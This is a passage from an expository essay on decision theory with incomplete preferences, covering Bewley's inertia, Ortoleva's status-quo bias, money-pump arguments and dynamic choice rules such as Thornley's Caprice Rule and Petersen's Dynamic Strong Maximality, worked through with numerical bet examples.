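Ortoleva finds the priors by defining a relation that ranks x above y if the agent would give up y for x. This relation is incomplete even though all the agent's rankings are complete, because the agent may refuse to trade A for B and also refuse to trade B for A. The relation also satisfies independence, so Bewley's theorem applies and supplies the priors. Ortoleva presents this as a behavioural justification for Bewley's theory, in which the incomplete preferences that Bewley assumed follow from status-quo bias.

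Bewley's theorem also requires the relation to be transitive. To show this, Ortoleva uses a lemma from Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005). Under their bias axiom, an agent that picks y from a menu of any size must also pick y from that menu when it already holds y. Suppose an agent holding x would accept y but not z. It picks y from a menu of all three. By the axiom, it would keep y if it already held y, so it would not give up y for z.

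The version of the axiom in Ortoleva's working paper covers only pairs. Under his wording, all five axioms can hold for an agent that accepts a trade only if it lowers neither payoff and raises at least one, or if it changes the payoffs by a positive multiple of (−1, 3). Starting from (0, 0), this agent accepts (−1, 3) and then trades that for (−1, 4), but it would refuse (−1, 4) if that came first. No set of priors can produce this pattern, so the theorem needs the menu version of the axiom.

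Ortoleva's dominance is slightly more permissive than Bewley's rule. When holding (0, 0), Ortoleva's agent accepts the borderline bet (6, −4), which Bewley's agent refuses because the bet's expected gain is zero if p = 0.4. The difference comes from continuity. Ortoleva's agent would accept (6, −4) with any bonus, however small, added to both payoffs, so by continuity it must also accept the bet with no bonus.

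Continuity also rules out a single prior. Suppose the agent's only prior were p = 0.5. Then (0, 0) and (1, −1) would have the same expected utility. An agent holding (0, 0) would accept (1, −1) plus any bonus, however small, so by continuity it would be willing to accept (1, −1) itself. By the same reasoning, an agent holding (1, −1) would be willing to accept (0, 0). But Status Quo Bias does not allow the agent to be willing to switch in both directions.

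Ortoleva proves that the set of priors extends in every possible direction, so with two states it is a range rather than a point. His theory therefore excludes the standard agent with one prior. There is always a gap between buying and selling prices, like the one between 0.4 and 0.6 for Bewley's agent.

### A single prior inside the set

Theorem 1 puts few restrictions on how the agent combines its expected utilities into a score. For Theorem 2, Ortoleva adds a sixth axiom, which applies the usual independence assumption to the ranking with no status quo. The score is then expected utility under a single prior ρ, which lies strictly inside the set Π. The agent behaves like a standard agent with prior ρ when there is no status quo. If there is a status quo, it uses all of Π to decide which options would justify leaving it, and ρ to choose among those options.

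Let Π again contain every probability of state 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, and let ρ be 0.55. The agent holds (0, 0). Under ρ, A = (10, −4) is worth 3.7 and B = (−4, 10) is worth 2.3. Both dominate (0, 0), so if the two strangers make their offers together, the agent takes A.

Now suppose the agent is offered B first and then A. It accepts B. If B then becomes its status quo, it refuses A, because A and B are incomparable under the unanimity rule. It ends up with B, which is worth 2.3 under its own single prior. It would have picked A, worth 3.7, from a menu containing both, so receiving the offers one at a time leaves it 1.4 worse off. If A had come first, the agent would have kept A and lost nothing.

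The loss depends on ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the two bets are worth the same, so the order causes no loss. As ρ approaches 0.6, the loss from receiving B first approaches 2.8. If ρ is below 0.5, the agent would pick B from a menu, so it loses by receiving A first.

With other bets, the order of offers can make the agent forgo most of its expected gain. Suppose it can get a sure 0.5 or the bet (10, −6), which is worth 0.4 if p = 0.4 and 2.8 if p = 0.55. Both dominate (0, 0), and the agent would choose the bet from a menu of the two. But if the sure 0.5 comes first, the agent takes it and then refuses the bet, giving up an expected 2.8 if p = 0.55, because the bet is worth 0.1 less than the sure 0.5 if p = 0.4.

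Ortoleva regards Theorem 2 as too restrictive, because people often avoid uncertain bets even when they hold nothing. In his Theorem 3, the agent has a smaller set of priors inside the larger one and ranks options by their worst case over the smaller set, as Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed. If the smaller set ran from 0.5 to 0.58, A's worst case would be 3 and B's would be 1.88. The agent would still take A from a menu and keep B if B came first.

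### What the status quo does to attitudes towards uncertainty

Ortoleva proves that holding a sure payoff always makes the agent more averse to uncertainty than it would be with no status quo. An uncertain holding can have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent with ρ = 0.55 chooses between a sure 3 and the bet (−3.9, 10.1), which pays 0.1 more than B in each state. The bet is worth 2.4 under ρ, so with no status quo the agent takes the sure 3. If it holds B, however, it takes the bet, which is better than B under every prior. The sure 3 is not, because B is worth 4.4 if p = 0.4. The agent would seem to like uncertainty to someone who ignored its holding, as did some laboratory subjects whom Roca, Hogarth and Maule endowed with ambiguous bets.

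A status quo can also affect a choice without being chosen. Ortoleva uses Theorem 2 to show why shares might have to offer a higher expected return than bonds, even when investors care only about expected money. Suppose, for example, that a share pays 12 in state 1 and 8 in state 2, while a bond pays 10 for certain. Market analysts and the investor's ρ both assign state 1 a probability of 0.5, so the expected payoffs are equal. The investor can buy one or the other, and its status quo is to buy neither.

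If both cost 9.8, the investor buys the bond. Under the investor's least favourable prior, 0.4, the share's expected payoff is 9.6, so buying it doesn't dominate staying out of the market. The investor will buy the share only if its price falls to 9.6. At that price, the share's expected return is 4.2% under the analysts' probability, compared with 2.0% for the bond. The investor never stays out of the market, but the option to do so determines the most it will pay for the share.

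The share has to be cheaper still if the investor already owns the bond. Buying the bond at 9.8 gave the investor a sure gain of 0.2, and the share's expected gain must match that under every prior. The investor therefore won't exchange the bond for the share unless the share costs 9.4 or less, which means an expected return of at least 6.4%.

### Is keeping B a mistake?

The agent that keeps B puts A ahead by 1.4 in its own ranking, which is a good reason to call its choice a mistake. Suppose it could pay a fee, before any offers arrived, to see both offers together instead of getting B first. It would in effect be choosing between B and A minus the fee. For any fee up to 1.6, both dominate (0, 0), so the agent would decide by ρ and be willing to pay up to 1.4. But once it holds B, it won't swap it for A even for free, although it has learned nothing about the two states since.

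Ortoleva's reasons for the bias don't fit this case well either. He suggests that when options are hard to compare, people fall back on the status quo because it is the obvious default, and because they are familiar with it and worry less about making a mistake. An agent that accepted B from a stranger a minute ago is barely more familiar with B than with A.

But ρ isn't the only probability the agent takes seriously. If p = 0.4, A is worth 2.8 less than B, so an agent that wants all its priors to agree before it gives something up has a reason to keep B. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) study a definition of rationality that would support keeping B. They call a choice non-deteriorating if the chosen option is at least as good as some reference option, which may be the status quo. The agent's choices meet this standard, since B was better than (0, 0) under every prior and B is at least as good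 as itself.

No one can exploit the agent either. Each trade it accepts raises its expected utility under ρ, which lies strictly inside the set of priors. Dominance allows a tie under some priors, but a change in expected utility that is never negative across the set and is positive somewhere in it must be positive at every prior strictly inside. The agent can therefore never return to an earlier holding, or to an earlier holding minus a fee.

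Whether the gap of 1.4 under ρ is a real loss depends on what ρ represents. In the stock-market example, ρ is the analysts' published estimate, and an investor who accepts that estimate has good reason to count the gap as a real loss. If ρ is just a way of choosing between acceptable improvements, the gap needn't be a loss, and the agent is in much the same position as Bewley's. We can't tell from the theorem which reading is right, because Ortoleva infers ρ from choices that would look the same on both. But the agent's change of mind about the fee is awkward on either reading, because it would have paid to get A instead of B and later turns down the same exchange for free.

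### Several utilities instead of several priors

Masatlioglu and Ok's models cover choice in general, so the options can be jobs or political candidates and don't need to have states or probabilities. In the most general version of their later model, the agent has a utility function U and, for each possible holding x, a set Q(x) of options it would be willing to give up x for. The agent maximises U over the whole menu when it has no status quo, and over the part of the menu that lies in Q(x) when it holds x.

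Their stronger bias axiom makes these sets transitive, so if y is in Q(x) and z is in Q(y), then z is in Q(x). When there are finitely many options, the agent then behaves as if it had several utility functions u₁, …, u_k. It leaves x only for options that score at least as high as x on all of them, and among those it picks the one with the highest total. Masatlioglu and Ok show that, in this finite case, the axioms behind this result are equivalent to those of their 2005 paper.

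The agent in the example fits this description with two utilities. Let u₁ be one quarter of a bet's expected utility at p = 0.4, and u₂ three quarters of its expected utility at p = 0.6. A scores 0.4 and 3.3, for a total of 3.7, and B scores 1.1 and 1.2, for a total of 2.3. These totals are the bets' expected utilities under ρ = 0.55. Each bet scores higher than (0, 0) on both utilities, but neither scores higher than the other on both.

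Without the stronger axiom, order can matter in a different way. Masatlioglu and Ok describe an agent that picks x over y when it holds z, but picks y when it holds x. It would trade z for x and x for y, but not z for y. They compare this to the attraction effect, in which a reference option changes the appeal of the others.

Suppose this agent starts with z and is offered x and y separately, and each offer it accepts becomes the status quo. If x comes first, it moves to x and then to y. If y comes first, it refuses y, accepts x, and ends with x, although it would now trade x for y. This can't happen to Bewley's agent, whose final holding is always undominated. But this agent still can't cycle, because U never falls when it moves, and rises with every move if the agent keeps its holding in a tie.

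### Lists, and status quos that move

In the models of Ortoleva and of Masatlioglu and Ok, the status quo is part of the choice problem and stays fixed while the agent chooses. The models don't cover what happens after the choice, and Ortoleva calls his static. The 1.4 loss appears only if we also assume that B replaces (0, 0) as the status quo.

Models of choice from lists treat the order of the options as part of the choice problem. Guney (2014), in *A theory of iterative choice in lists*, studies a person who compares a current "survivor" with the next item, which may replace it. She also characterises versions that favour early or late items, and shows how an outsider who can't see the order could tell whether a person's choices might come from this procedure. The survivor is a moving status quo, like the option in the register in Rubinstein and Salant's successive choice, a procedure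 Bewley's agent also follows. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, the reference point is fixed as the first item on the list, which determines how the person ranks everything after it.

Rubinstein and Salant also consider an outsider who doesn't know the order and records, for each set of options, every option that the person chooses under some order. If the person satisfies partition independence, these records obey the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of whether a single ranking could explain someone's choices. The records of Bewley's agent violate the axiom. When the offers are B and (9, −5), the agent can end with either. When A is added, it can still end with B but never with (9, −5). The axiom requires (9, −5) to remain possible if B does.

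If the order is random, another sign to look for is that removing some options makes a remaining one less likely to be chosen. Rubinstein and Salant prove that this can happen exactly when partition independence fails. For Bewley's agent, removing (9, −5) from the three offers lowers the chance of ending with A from two thirds to one half.

*Choice by iterative search* (Masatlioglu and Nakajima, 2013) lets the status quo change while the menu stays the same. In its example, a shopper browses a website where each product's page suggests a few alternatives. The shopper goes to the best of these, sees new suggestions there, and stops when no suggestion is better than the current product. The shopper has a complete ranking but notices only part of the menu at a time, so the final choice can depend on which page came first.

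| Model | When the agent leaves its current option | Status quo |
|---|---|---|
| Bewley, simplest inertia | The offer is better under every prior | Moves with each trade |
| Ortoleva | An option is at least as good under every prior and better under some | Fixed |
| Masatlioglu and Ok, several utilities | An option is at least as good on every utility | Fixed |
| Rubinstein and Salant, successive choice | The next item beats the one in the register | Moves along the list |
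| Guney | The next item replaces the survivor | Moves along the list |
| Masatlioglu and Nakajima | The agent notices a better option from where it is | Moves within a fixed menu |

Letting the status quo move makes a difference for Ortoleva's agent only when offers arrive separately. If the agent sees the whole menu at once, it moves directly from (0, 0) to the option that is best under ρ among those that dominate (0, 0). Any option that dominated this one would also dominate (0, 0) and be worth more under ρ, so the agent would already have picked it.

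When they do, fixing the status quo removes the order effect. Suppose Ortoleva's agent keeps comparing every offer with (0, 0), even after it has traded, and uses ρ to choose between its current holding and any new offer that dominates (0, 0). If B comes first, the agent takes it, then trades it for A when A arrives. If A comes first, the agent takes A and refuses B. It always ends with the best offer under ρ among those that dominate (0, 0).

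A fixed status quo would expose Bewley's agent to a sure loss, because that agent has no ranking of the bets that dominate (0, 0). Here ρ ranks them. By that ranking, an agent with a fixed status quo never does worse than one whose status quo moves, since every holding the second agent can reach also dominates (0, 0). But some of the trades made by the agent with a fixed status quo lose under some of its priors. For example, swapping B for A loses 2.8 if p = 0.4.

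An agent can't measure offers against its first holding forever, though. Someone who bought a house ten years ago doesn't judge a new offer against the flat they rented before. If B became the status quo after a month, the agent would trade it for A in the first week but refuse the same trade in the sixth. Ortoleva mentions deriving the status quo within the theory as a possible extension of his work, which he expects would need a dynamic model.

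## Insurance that might be offered later

In the examples so far, the agent judges each offer without knowing what will come next. Suppose instead that it holds O = (0, 0) and knows that one stranger will offer it A = (10, −4) and that another will then offer it B = (−4, 10). It can now choose among four plans: keep O throughout, take A and keep it, refuse A and take B, or take A and then swap it for B. Keeping O is worse than each of the others under every prior. The other three plans end with A or B, which are incomparable, so the agent may choose any of them. The order of the offers therefore no longer determines which bet it ends up with.

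One of these plans includes a swap from A to B, which the agent would refuse if B came as a surprise. Bewley accepts that when an agent foresees its offers, some of its successive choices might be intransitive. The agent still can't be money-pumped, because it won't choose a plan if another available plan is better under every prior. If it also expected an offer of (9, −5), it might plan to move from A to B, but it wouldn't plan to then move from B to (9, −5), because stopping at A would pay 1 more in every state.

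The moving status quo depends on the agent not having foreseen the offers. Bewley has separate versions of inertia for offers that completely surprise the agent, offers it expects, and offers it could have thought of but didn't.

### Offers that come as a surprise

In standard decision theory, an agent chooses a single plan at the start of life that settles what to do in every situation that might arise. A surprise is a situation that the plan left out because the agent gave it no chance of happening. When a surprise occurs, Bewley treats the existing plan as the status quo. If the agent can still carry out that plan, it switches to a new one only if the new one is better under every prior.

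The agent's plan matters more here than its current holdings. Someone who owns shares and plans to sell them on Friday should compare a surprise offer on Wednesday with selling on Friday, not with keeping the shares for good. Once the agent accepts an offer, its plan changes, and it compares the next surprise offer with the new plan. As before, a pump is impossible because every change of plan raises expected utility under every prior.

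A person can be surprised in this sense only by an event they gave zero probability, and ruling out something that then happens sounds like a mistake. Bewley replies that a false assumption is not irrational unless the person had good reason to doubt it. That seems right when the first stranger offers a bet. But an agent that has met ten such strangers and still rules out an eleventh has good reason to doubt its assumption, so this version of inertia no longer excuses it.

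### Offers that the agent expects

In Bewley's second version, the agent knows that new opportunities will arise and includes them in its plan from the start. Its total utility is the sum of what it gets from each opportunity, and it gets zero from any it leaves alone. A plan has the inertia property if the agent uses an opportunity only when, judged at the time, doing so is better under every prior than leaving it alone and otherwise following the plan.

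The status quo is now "not using this opportunity", and accepting an offer needn't change it. If the agent has bet on tomorrow's rain and someone then offers it a bet on an election, it compares the election bet with no election bet. Bets on the same event, such as A and B, belong to a single opportunity, and the agent's choices there have to beat (0, 0). But it doesn't have to compare B with A just because it took A first. A pump is impossible because the plan as a whole is undominated.

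There may be no plan that is undominated and also has the inertia property. Bewley remarks that trivial examples show this, though he doesn't give one. In one simple case, the priors again give state 1 a probability from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent knows that it will get two offers, (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1). This time it can take both. Each bet is worth −0.14 under one extreme prior and 0.24 under the other, so a plan with the inertia property must refuse both. But the two together pay 0.1 in each state, so taking both is better under every prior.

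The problem arises because both bets depend on the same event. Suppose instead that the second bet is on an unrelated event whose probability is also between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent's set of priors can then include one under which the two events are independent and each bet has a 0.4 chance of winning. Under that prior, the pair is worth −0.28, so refusing both is undominated.

Bewley's Theorem 3 generalises this. It states that an undominated plan with the inertia property exists if the opportunities are independent, together with a technical condition that any two final states differ in what at least one opportunity could pay. Independence has three parts:

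- For any combination of priors that the agent allows for the separate opportunities, its overall set contains a prior that combines them and treats the opportunities as independent. Not every prior in the set has to do so.
- What the agent knows when an opportunity arises has no bearing on how well that opportunity will pay.
- What the agent does with one opportunity doesn't affect the payoff from another.

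To prove the theorem, Bewley treats each opportunity as a separate problem. The agent leaves an opportunity alone if no way of using it is better under every prior. Otherwise, it picks an undominated way of using it that is better than leaving it alone under every prior. Each of these choices is best under at least one prior for that opportunity. By independence, the overall set contains a prior that combines these priors and under which the opportunities are unrelated. Under this prior, information about one opportunity doesn't help with another, so no plan can do better than making the best choice in each. The combined plan is therefore best under this prior, so no other plan is better under every prior in the set.

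Bewley thinks his conditions could be weakened, but that some independence assumption is necessary. This limits how much of ordinary life the theorem covers, because a person's wages, the price of their house and the value of their savings may all depend on the same local industry.

### A loan and an insurance policy

Bewley gives an example showing that the agent can go wrong by ignoring offers it considers unlikely and treating them as surprises if they come.

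There are three periods. The agent spends money in periods 0 and 2, and spending x in a period gives it utility log(1 + x). It earns nothing until period 2, when its income will be 3 in the low state or 5 in the high state. It can borrow in period 0 without interest and must repay the loan in period 2. Across its priors, the probability p of the low state ranges from 1/6 to 1/3. In period 1, someone may offer it insurance that pays two units in the low state for every unit it gives up in the high state. The agent assigns a small probability α to this offer.

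Suppose the agent ignores the possible offer when it decides how much to borrow. If p = 1/3, the best amount is 2, which leaves it 1 to spend in the low state and 3 in the high state. If p = 1/6, the best amount is about 2.2. Any amount from 2 to about 2.2 is undominated, and the agent borrows 2.

Then the insurance offer arrives. At spending levels of 2, 1 and 3, an extra unit of spending is worth 1/3 in period 0, 1/2 in the low state and 1/4 in the high state. If the agent buys a small amount a of insurance, it gains a in the low state and gives up a/2 in the high state. Under the prior p = 1/6, this changes its expected utility by

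(1/6)(a/2) − (5/6)(a/8) = −a/48.

Larger purchases do worse per unit, because each further unit adds less utility in the low state and takes away more in the high state. Buying *a* units therefore lowers expected utility by at least *a*/48, so the agent refuses. Under *p* = 1/3, a small purchase would have raised expected utility by *a*/12, so the agent can't rank buying and not buying.

Now suppose that the agent had taken the offer into account in period 0. Bewley considers a plan to borrow a little more, ε, and to buy ε units of insurance if the offer comes. For small ε, the gain per unit of ε is

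α[1/3 − (3/8)(1 − p)] + (1 − α)[1/3 − p/2 − (1 − p)/4].

The first bracket applies if the insurance is offered. The agent gains 1/3 from spending more in period 0. In the low state, the insurance payment exactly covers the larger repayment, so nothing changes. In the high state, which has probability 1 − p, the agent repays one more unit and gives up another half unit for the insurance. Each of these 3/2 units is worth 1/4, so the agent loses 3/8.

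In the second bracket, there is no offer. The agent again gains 1/3 in period 0 but must repay one more unit in both states. That unit is worth 1/2 in the low state and 1/4 in the high state.

| Small change to the original plan | Gain per unit if p = 1/6 | Gain per unit if p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow more, without insurance | 1/24 | 0 |
| Buy insurance, without borrowing more | −1/48 | 1/12 |
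| Borrow more and buy insurance | 1/48 | 1/12 |

If we weight the first and last rows by the chance of each case, the total is (2 − α)/48 when p = 1/6 and α/12 when p = 1/3. Both are positive however small α is, and the total is linear in p between them. So if ε is small enough, the new plan is better than the old one under every prior.

Combining the extra borrowing with the insurance works because, under each prior, one gains the agent more than the other loses. If p = 1/6, the agent had borrowed too little, and borrowing more gains it more than the insurance costs. If p = 1/3, it had borrowed the right amount, so borrowing slightly more does almost no harm, and the insurance is worth more than its price.

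The agent could also buy much more insurance than in Bewley's version. For example, if there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the insurance will be offered, the agent could borrow 2.02 and plan to buy 4/3 units, which would leave it with the same amount to spend in both states. This would raise its expected utility by about 0.00012 if p = 1/6 and by 0.00045 if p = 1/3. These gains are very small, equivalent to about 0.0004 and 0.0013 extra units of spending in period 0.

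When the offer arrives, an agent with this plan will buy the insurance, even though buying is still worse if p = 1/6. Buying is now its status quo, and since not buying would be worse if p = 1/3, the agent keeps to it. So two agents with the same priors and almost the same debt respond to the same offer in opposite ways because only one of them planned for it. Bewley's rule for expected offers would not allow the purchase, because buying isn't better than not buying under every prior. Theorem 3 doesn't apply because the loan and the insurance both depend on income in period 2.

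### Two reasonable decisions that don't fit together

Borrowing 2 is undominated if the agent ignores the insurance, and refusing the insurance is reasonable once it has borrowed 2. But borrowing only 2 is best if p = 1/3, while refusing the insurance is right only if p is at most 1/5. No single prior supports both decisions, which is why another plan can do better than the two together under every prior.

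An agent with a single prior would not make this combination of choices, even if it forgot about the insurance when borrowing. With p = 1/3, it would borrow 2 and then buy the insurance; if it had planned ahead, it would have borrowed slightly more. With p = 1/6, it would borrow about 2.2 and refuse the insurance, and it would have made the same choices if it had planned ahead.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses an agent that takes one path and then learns that the other would have led to something better. The essay attributes this to the agent's unawareness rather than its incomplete preferences, since an agent with complete preferences can have the same regret. In the insurance problem, the incomplete preferences also matter. Forgetting about the offer explains why the agent borrowed 2, but the agent refuses the insurance because its priors disagree.

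Bewley notes that the agent could have chosen its loan to suit some probability below 1/3 and then rationally planned to refuse the insurance. This is true only for probabilities up to about 0.19, such as p = 1/6. An agent that borrowed the best amount for p = 1/4 and planned to refuse would do better under every prior by borrowing a little more and insuring.

One might therefore want agents to choose only plans that are best under a prior well inside the set. Bewley rejects this rule because it could conflict with inertia. Sometimes the only undominated plan that beats the status quo is best under a prior near the edge of the set.

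### Planning with limited foresight

Bewley's third version of inertia is for an agent that didn't think about an offer but would have given it some chance if it had. When the agent becomes aware of an offer it has no plan for, it accepts only if accepting is an improvement from its point of view at that time. The insurance example shows that this rule can leave the agent with a dominated plan, so Bewley can't defend the rule by arguing that unlikely offers don't matter.

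Bewley's defence is that nobody can plan a whole life in advance. Faster computers wouldn't help, he writes, since "the limiting factor is imagination, not computational capacity". People who can't plan for everything will sometimes have to change their plans, and under inertia they do so only when the change is an improvement. He admits that this may sound conservative and boring, but it makes life simpler, because people change their plans less often and can dismiss many new alternatives.

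This defence works better for someone who never thought of insurance than for someone who knows that the offer has a probability of α, because the second person has already imagined the offer and only has to do the sums. Even then, if the chance of an offer is one in a hundred, the plan with 4/3 units of insurance gains so little that a few minutes' thought could easily be more effort than it is worth, and Bewley's example leaves out that effort.

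Bewley (1987), in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, shows that in some circumstances an agent can achieve an undominated plan by making a finite calculation in each period. This calculation leaves out the distant future and could also leave out unlikely events. He compares this agent to a satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term for someone who settles for an option that is good enough.

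Bewley also sketches a more formal version of his third assumption. At each stage, the agent has a simplified model of its situation and a rule, possibly a rule of thumb, for choosing a plan in any such model. It keeps the rule as long as the resulting plan is undominated in the latest model. Otherwise, it switches to a rule whose plan is better under every prior in that model.

| Offers | Status quo | Does an accepted offer replace it? | What prevents a pump |
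|---|---|---|---|
| Complete surprises | The current plan | Yes | Every change is better under every prior |
| Expected and independent | Not using the opportunity | Not necessarily | The whole plan is undominated |
| Not planned for | The current rough plan or rule | Yes, if the plan or rule changes | Every change is an improvement in the current model |

Bewley says a pump is impossible in the third case for the same reasons as in the others. But each simplified model has its own set of priors. As with drifting priors, the guarantee against a pump fails unless some prior stays in the set from one model to the next.

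Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, offers a way to improve the first plan. His agent also has to work with a simplified model, which it enriches before each new decision. But it knows that its model stops short, so it estimates how good each position where the model ends will turn out to be, as chess programs do with positions too deep to analyse fully. In the loan problem, the agent would estimate how well off it would be in period 1 with a debt of 2 or 2.02, allowing for the chance of something useful turning up, even if it had no idea what. The estimate could be wrong, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that nothing will turn up.

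Hammond's agent maximises expected utility within each model, so it doesn't need inertia. He warns that an agent that ignores future changes to its model will end up "lurching from one model to the next". Inertia reduces the lurching because Bewley's agent keeps its plan until it finds a better one, but inertia doesn't improve the agent's initial plan.

Whether the agent that borrowed 2 was irrational depends on which possibilities we hold it responsible for considering. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the consistency of a person's choices over time should be judged by the contingencies they envisage and plan for, not by a list fixed independently of them. By that standard, an agent that never thought of insurance did not go back on any plan when it refused the offer. Someone who thinks it should have considered the offer will still fault it for borrowing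 2. Bewley leaves the question open, admitting that rationality becomes ambiguous once people can't plan for everything. He says the best one can do is imagine how a wise person would pursue their own interests. He thinks such a person might well show inertia, and that there seems to be little more to say.

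## A swap that opens the way to a better one

Sometimes an agent can reach a better bet only by first accepting one that it can't rank against the bet it has. Suppose Bewley's agent holds A = (10, −4), and a dealer offers B = (−4, 10) in exchange. The dealer will offer a second swap only if the agent accepts the first.

In the souring sequence, the second offer is A-minus = (9, −5), which pays 1 less than A in each state. In the sweetening sequence, it is A-plus = (11, −3), which pays 1 more than A in each state. The probability p that the agent's priors give state 1 still ranges from 0.4 to 0.6.

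| Bet | Expected utility if p = 0.4 | Expected utility if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus = (11, −3) | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| A = (10, −4) | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| A-minus = (9, −5) | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| B = (−4, 10) | 4.4 | 1.6 |

B is worth more than each of the three versions of A if p = 0.4 and less than each if p = 0.6, so the agent can't rank B against any of them.

An agent that compares each offer with what it holds will refuse B in both sequences and keep A. This avoids a loss of 1 in every state in the souring sequence, but forgoes a gain of 1 in every state in the sweetening sequence. The agent would still refuse B if the second offer were worth 1,000 more than A, because it compares B only with A.

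This is consistent with the result that the agent's final holding is undominated among the offers it has seen, because that result assumed that each offer was open whatever the agent had done before. If the dealer offered A-plus to everyone, the agent would refuse B and trade A for A-plus, whichever order the offers came in. Here the agent refuses B and so is never offered A-plus, which is available only to someone holding B.

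When the agent could end with A or B depending on which came first, it had no reason to call either result worse. In the sweetening sequence, it has a reason to call A worse than A-plus, because it prefers A-plus under every prior. As with the loan and the insurance, a plan can be better under every prior even though one of its steps is not.

### Precaution and its price

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson begins his case against incomplete preferences with the souring sequence, which he calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. An agent without inertia may make both swaps, as in the earlier money pump. But it need not make the second, so a dealer might end up only trading B for A. Gustafsson therefore looks for a stronger argument.

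Gustafsson argues that if the sequence of two swaps is irrational, at least one of the swaps must be. He rules out the second by a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. By then the agent can no longer get A, and it has no preference between B and A-minus, so the first swap must be the mistake. Gustafsson adds that a choice can't become irrational because of what the agent actually does later, so accepting B was a mistake even if the agent would have stopped there. A rational agent refuses B as a precaution, as Bewley's agent does.

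But this precaution can itself cost the agent money. Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump needs two more bets, which in this example could be A-minus-minus = (8, −6) and B-minus = (−5, 9). The agent holds A and knows that it will get up to four offers, in the order A-minus, A-minus-minus, B, B-minus. The series ends as soon as it accepts one. It reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer, it can't rank A against B-minus, so it might take either.
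- At the third, it should accept B. Refusing might leave it with B-minus, which is worse than B, and can't get it anything it prefers to B.
- At the second, the choice is in effect between A-minus-minus and B. It can't rank these, so it might take either.
- At the first, it should accept A-minus. Refusing might leave it with A-minus-minus, and can't get it anything it prefers to A-minus.

So the agent accepts the first offer and loses 1 in each state, although it could have kept A by refusing all four. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences.

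Bewley's agent refuses all four offers and loses nothing. By Gustafsson's principle, it still makes a mistake at the third offer, where it should swap A for B in case it later takes B-minus. But the agent won't take B-minus, and it can know this in advance. Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the agent believes it will do. The argument would fail if departing from inertia were irrational, but Bewley says only that inertia is consistent with rationality.

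The disagreement is therefore over whether an agent must guard against every choice it could rationally make, including those it reliably won't make. It is hard to see why it should. An agent with dependable inertia would give up 1 in every state to prevent later choices that it wasn't going to make anyway.

### Mandler's defence of the status quo

Mandler again explains status quo maintenance by fixed but incomplete preferences. The title of his next paper on the subject, *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005), refers to the intransitive choices that such preferences can produce. The agent refuses to trade A-minus for B, or B for A, but it will trade A-minus for A. Someone who took every choice to reveal a preference would conclude that A-minus is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as A, and A is better than A-minus. As before, no dealer can profit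 from this apparent cycle.

In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler holds that people can pursue their interests rationally without forming a preference between every pair of options. They still have to choose. One way he gives is to keep the status quo, which he discusses under the heading "Choice without Preference", and another is to use the worst-case rule.

In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield also considers it reasonable to keep the status quo when options are incommensurate. He uses this to answer Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who argue that "better than" is not transitive.

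This defence works well for the souring sequence. It also works for an agent that refuses B without knowing about A-plus, since that agent keeps its original bet and is no worse off. But an agent that knows about both offers can't defend keeping A by saying that it trades only for unambiguous improvements, because making both swaps is an unambiguous improvement.

### Is the rule or the preference at fault?

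This question matters to the philosopher Elliott Thornley because he has proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that let people shut them down. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had suggested that agents with incomplete preferences trade only for something they strictly prefer to what they hold. Thornley grants that an agent following this rule misses A-plus, but he attributes the failure to the rule rather than to the agent's preferences.

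His alternative, the Caprice Rule, compares whole sequences of trades. In terms of priors, the agent must not follow a sequence that ends with x if another available sequence ends with a y that is at least as good under every prior and better under at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. In the souring sequence it can end with A or B, but not with A-minus. In the sweetening sequence it can end with B or A-plus, but not with A.

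Complete preferences alone wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent with a single prior can also miss A-plus with the same bets if it considers one offer at a time. If its prior for state 1 is above 0.5, it prefers A to B and refuses the first swap. At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent, and it also refuses if it keeps what it has in a tie. It makes both swaps only if its prior is between 13/28 (about 0.464) and 0.5. Below that range it takes B and keeps it, which is no mistake because it prefers B to A-plus.

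Thornley poses a dilemma for anyone who uses the sweetening sequence to argue for complete preferences. If the agent knows about A-plus, it can follow the Caprice Rule and avoid ending with A. If it doesn't know, he doubts that its choice should be called dominated, and compares the choice to not buying a lottery ticket that would have won. An agent that never learns what it missed also has no reason to change its preferences.

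But the Caprice Rule has its own drawback, because in both sequences it lets the agent swap A for B and stop there. If p = 0.6, B is worth 2.8 less than A. The agent therefore loses Bewley's guarantee that each holding is better than the last under every prior. The rule is meant to avoid missing a gain of 1 in each state, but it may leave the agent 14 worse off in state 1.

### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen's article on this problem, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. His earlier essay, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, states a rule similar to Thornley's and proves what the rule achieves. The essay calls an agent invulnerable if no one can force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a foreseeable sure loss or passes up a foreseeable sure gain.

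The rule builds on what Bradley (2015) calls Strong Maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option to which it prefers another available option. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. The second step eliminates nothing for Bewley's agent, because if two bets have the same expected utility under every prior, the agent prefers any option to one bet only if it also prefers that option to the other. The strongly maximal options are therefore the undominated ones.

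Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this to plans. At any point, the agent may follow a plan if and only if

1. the plan is strongly maximal among those it can still carry out, and
2. no other strongly maximal plan was previously better.

The second condition has to cover plans that the agent can no longer carry out. Otherwise an agent that had swapped A for B could then swap B for A-minus, since B doesn't beat A-minus.

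| Sequence | Plans allowed at the start | Plans allowed after swapping A for B |
|---|---|---|
| Souring | Keep A, or swap once and keep B | Keep B |
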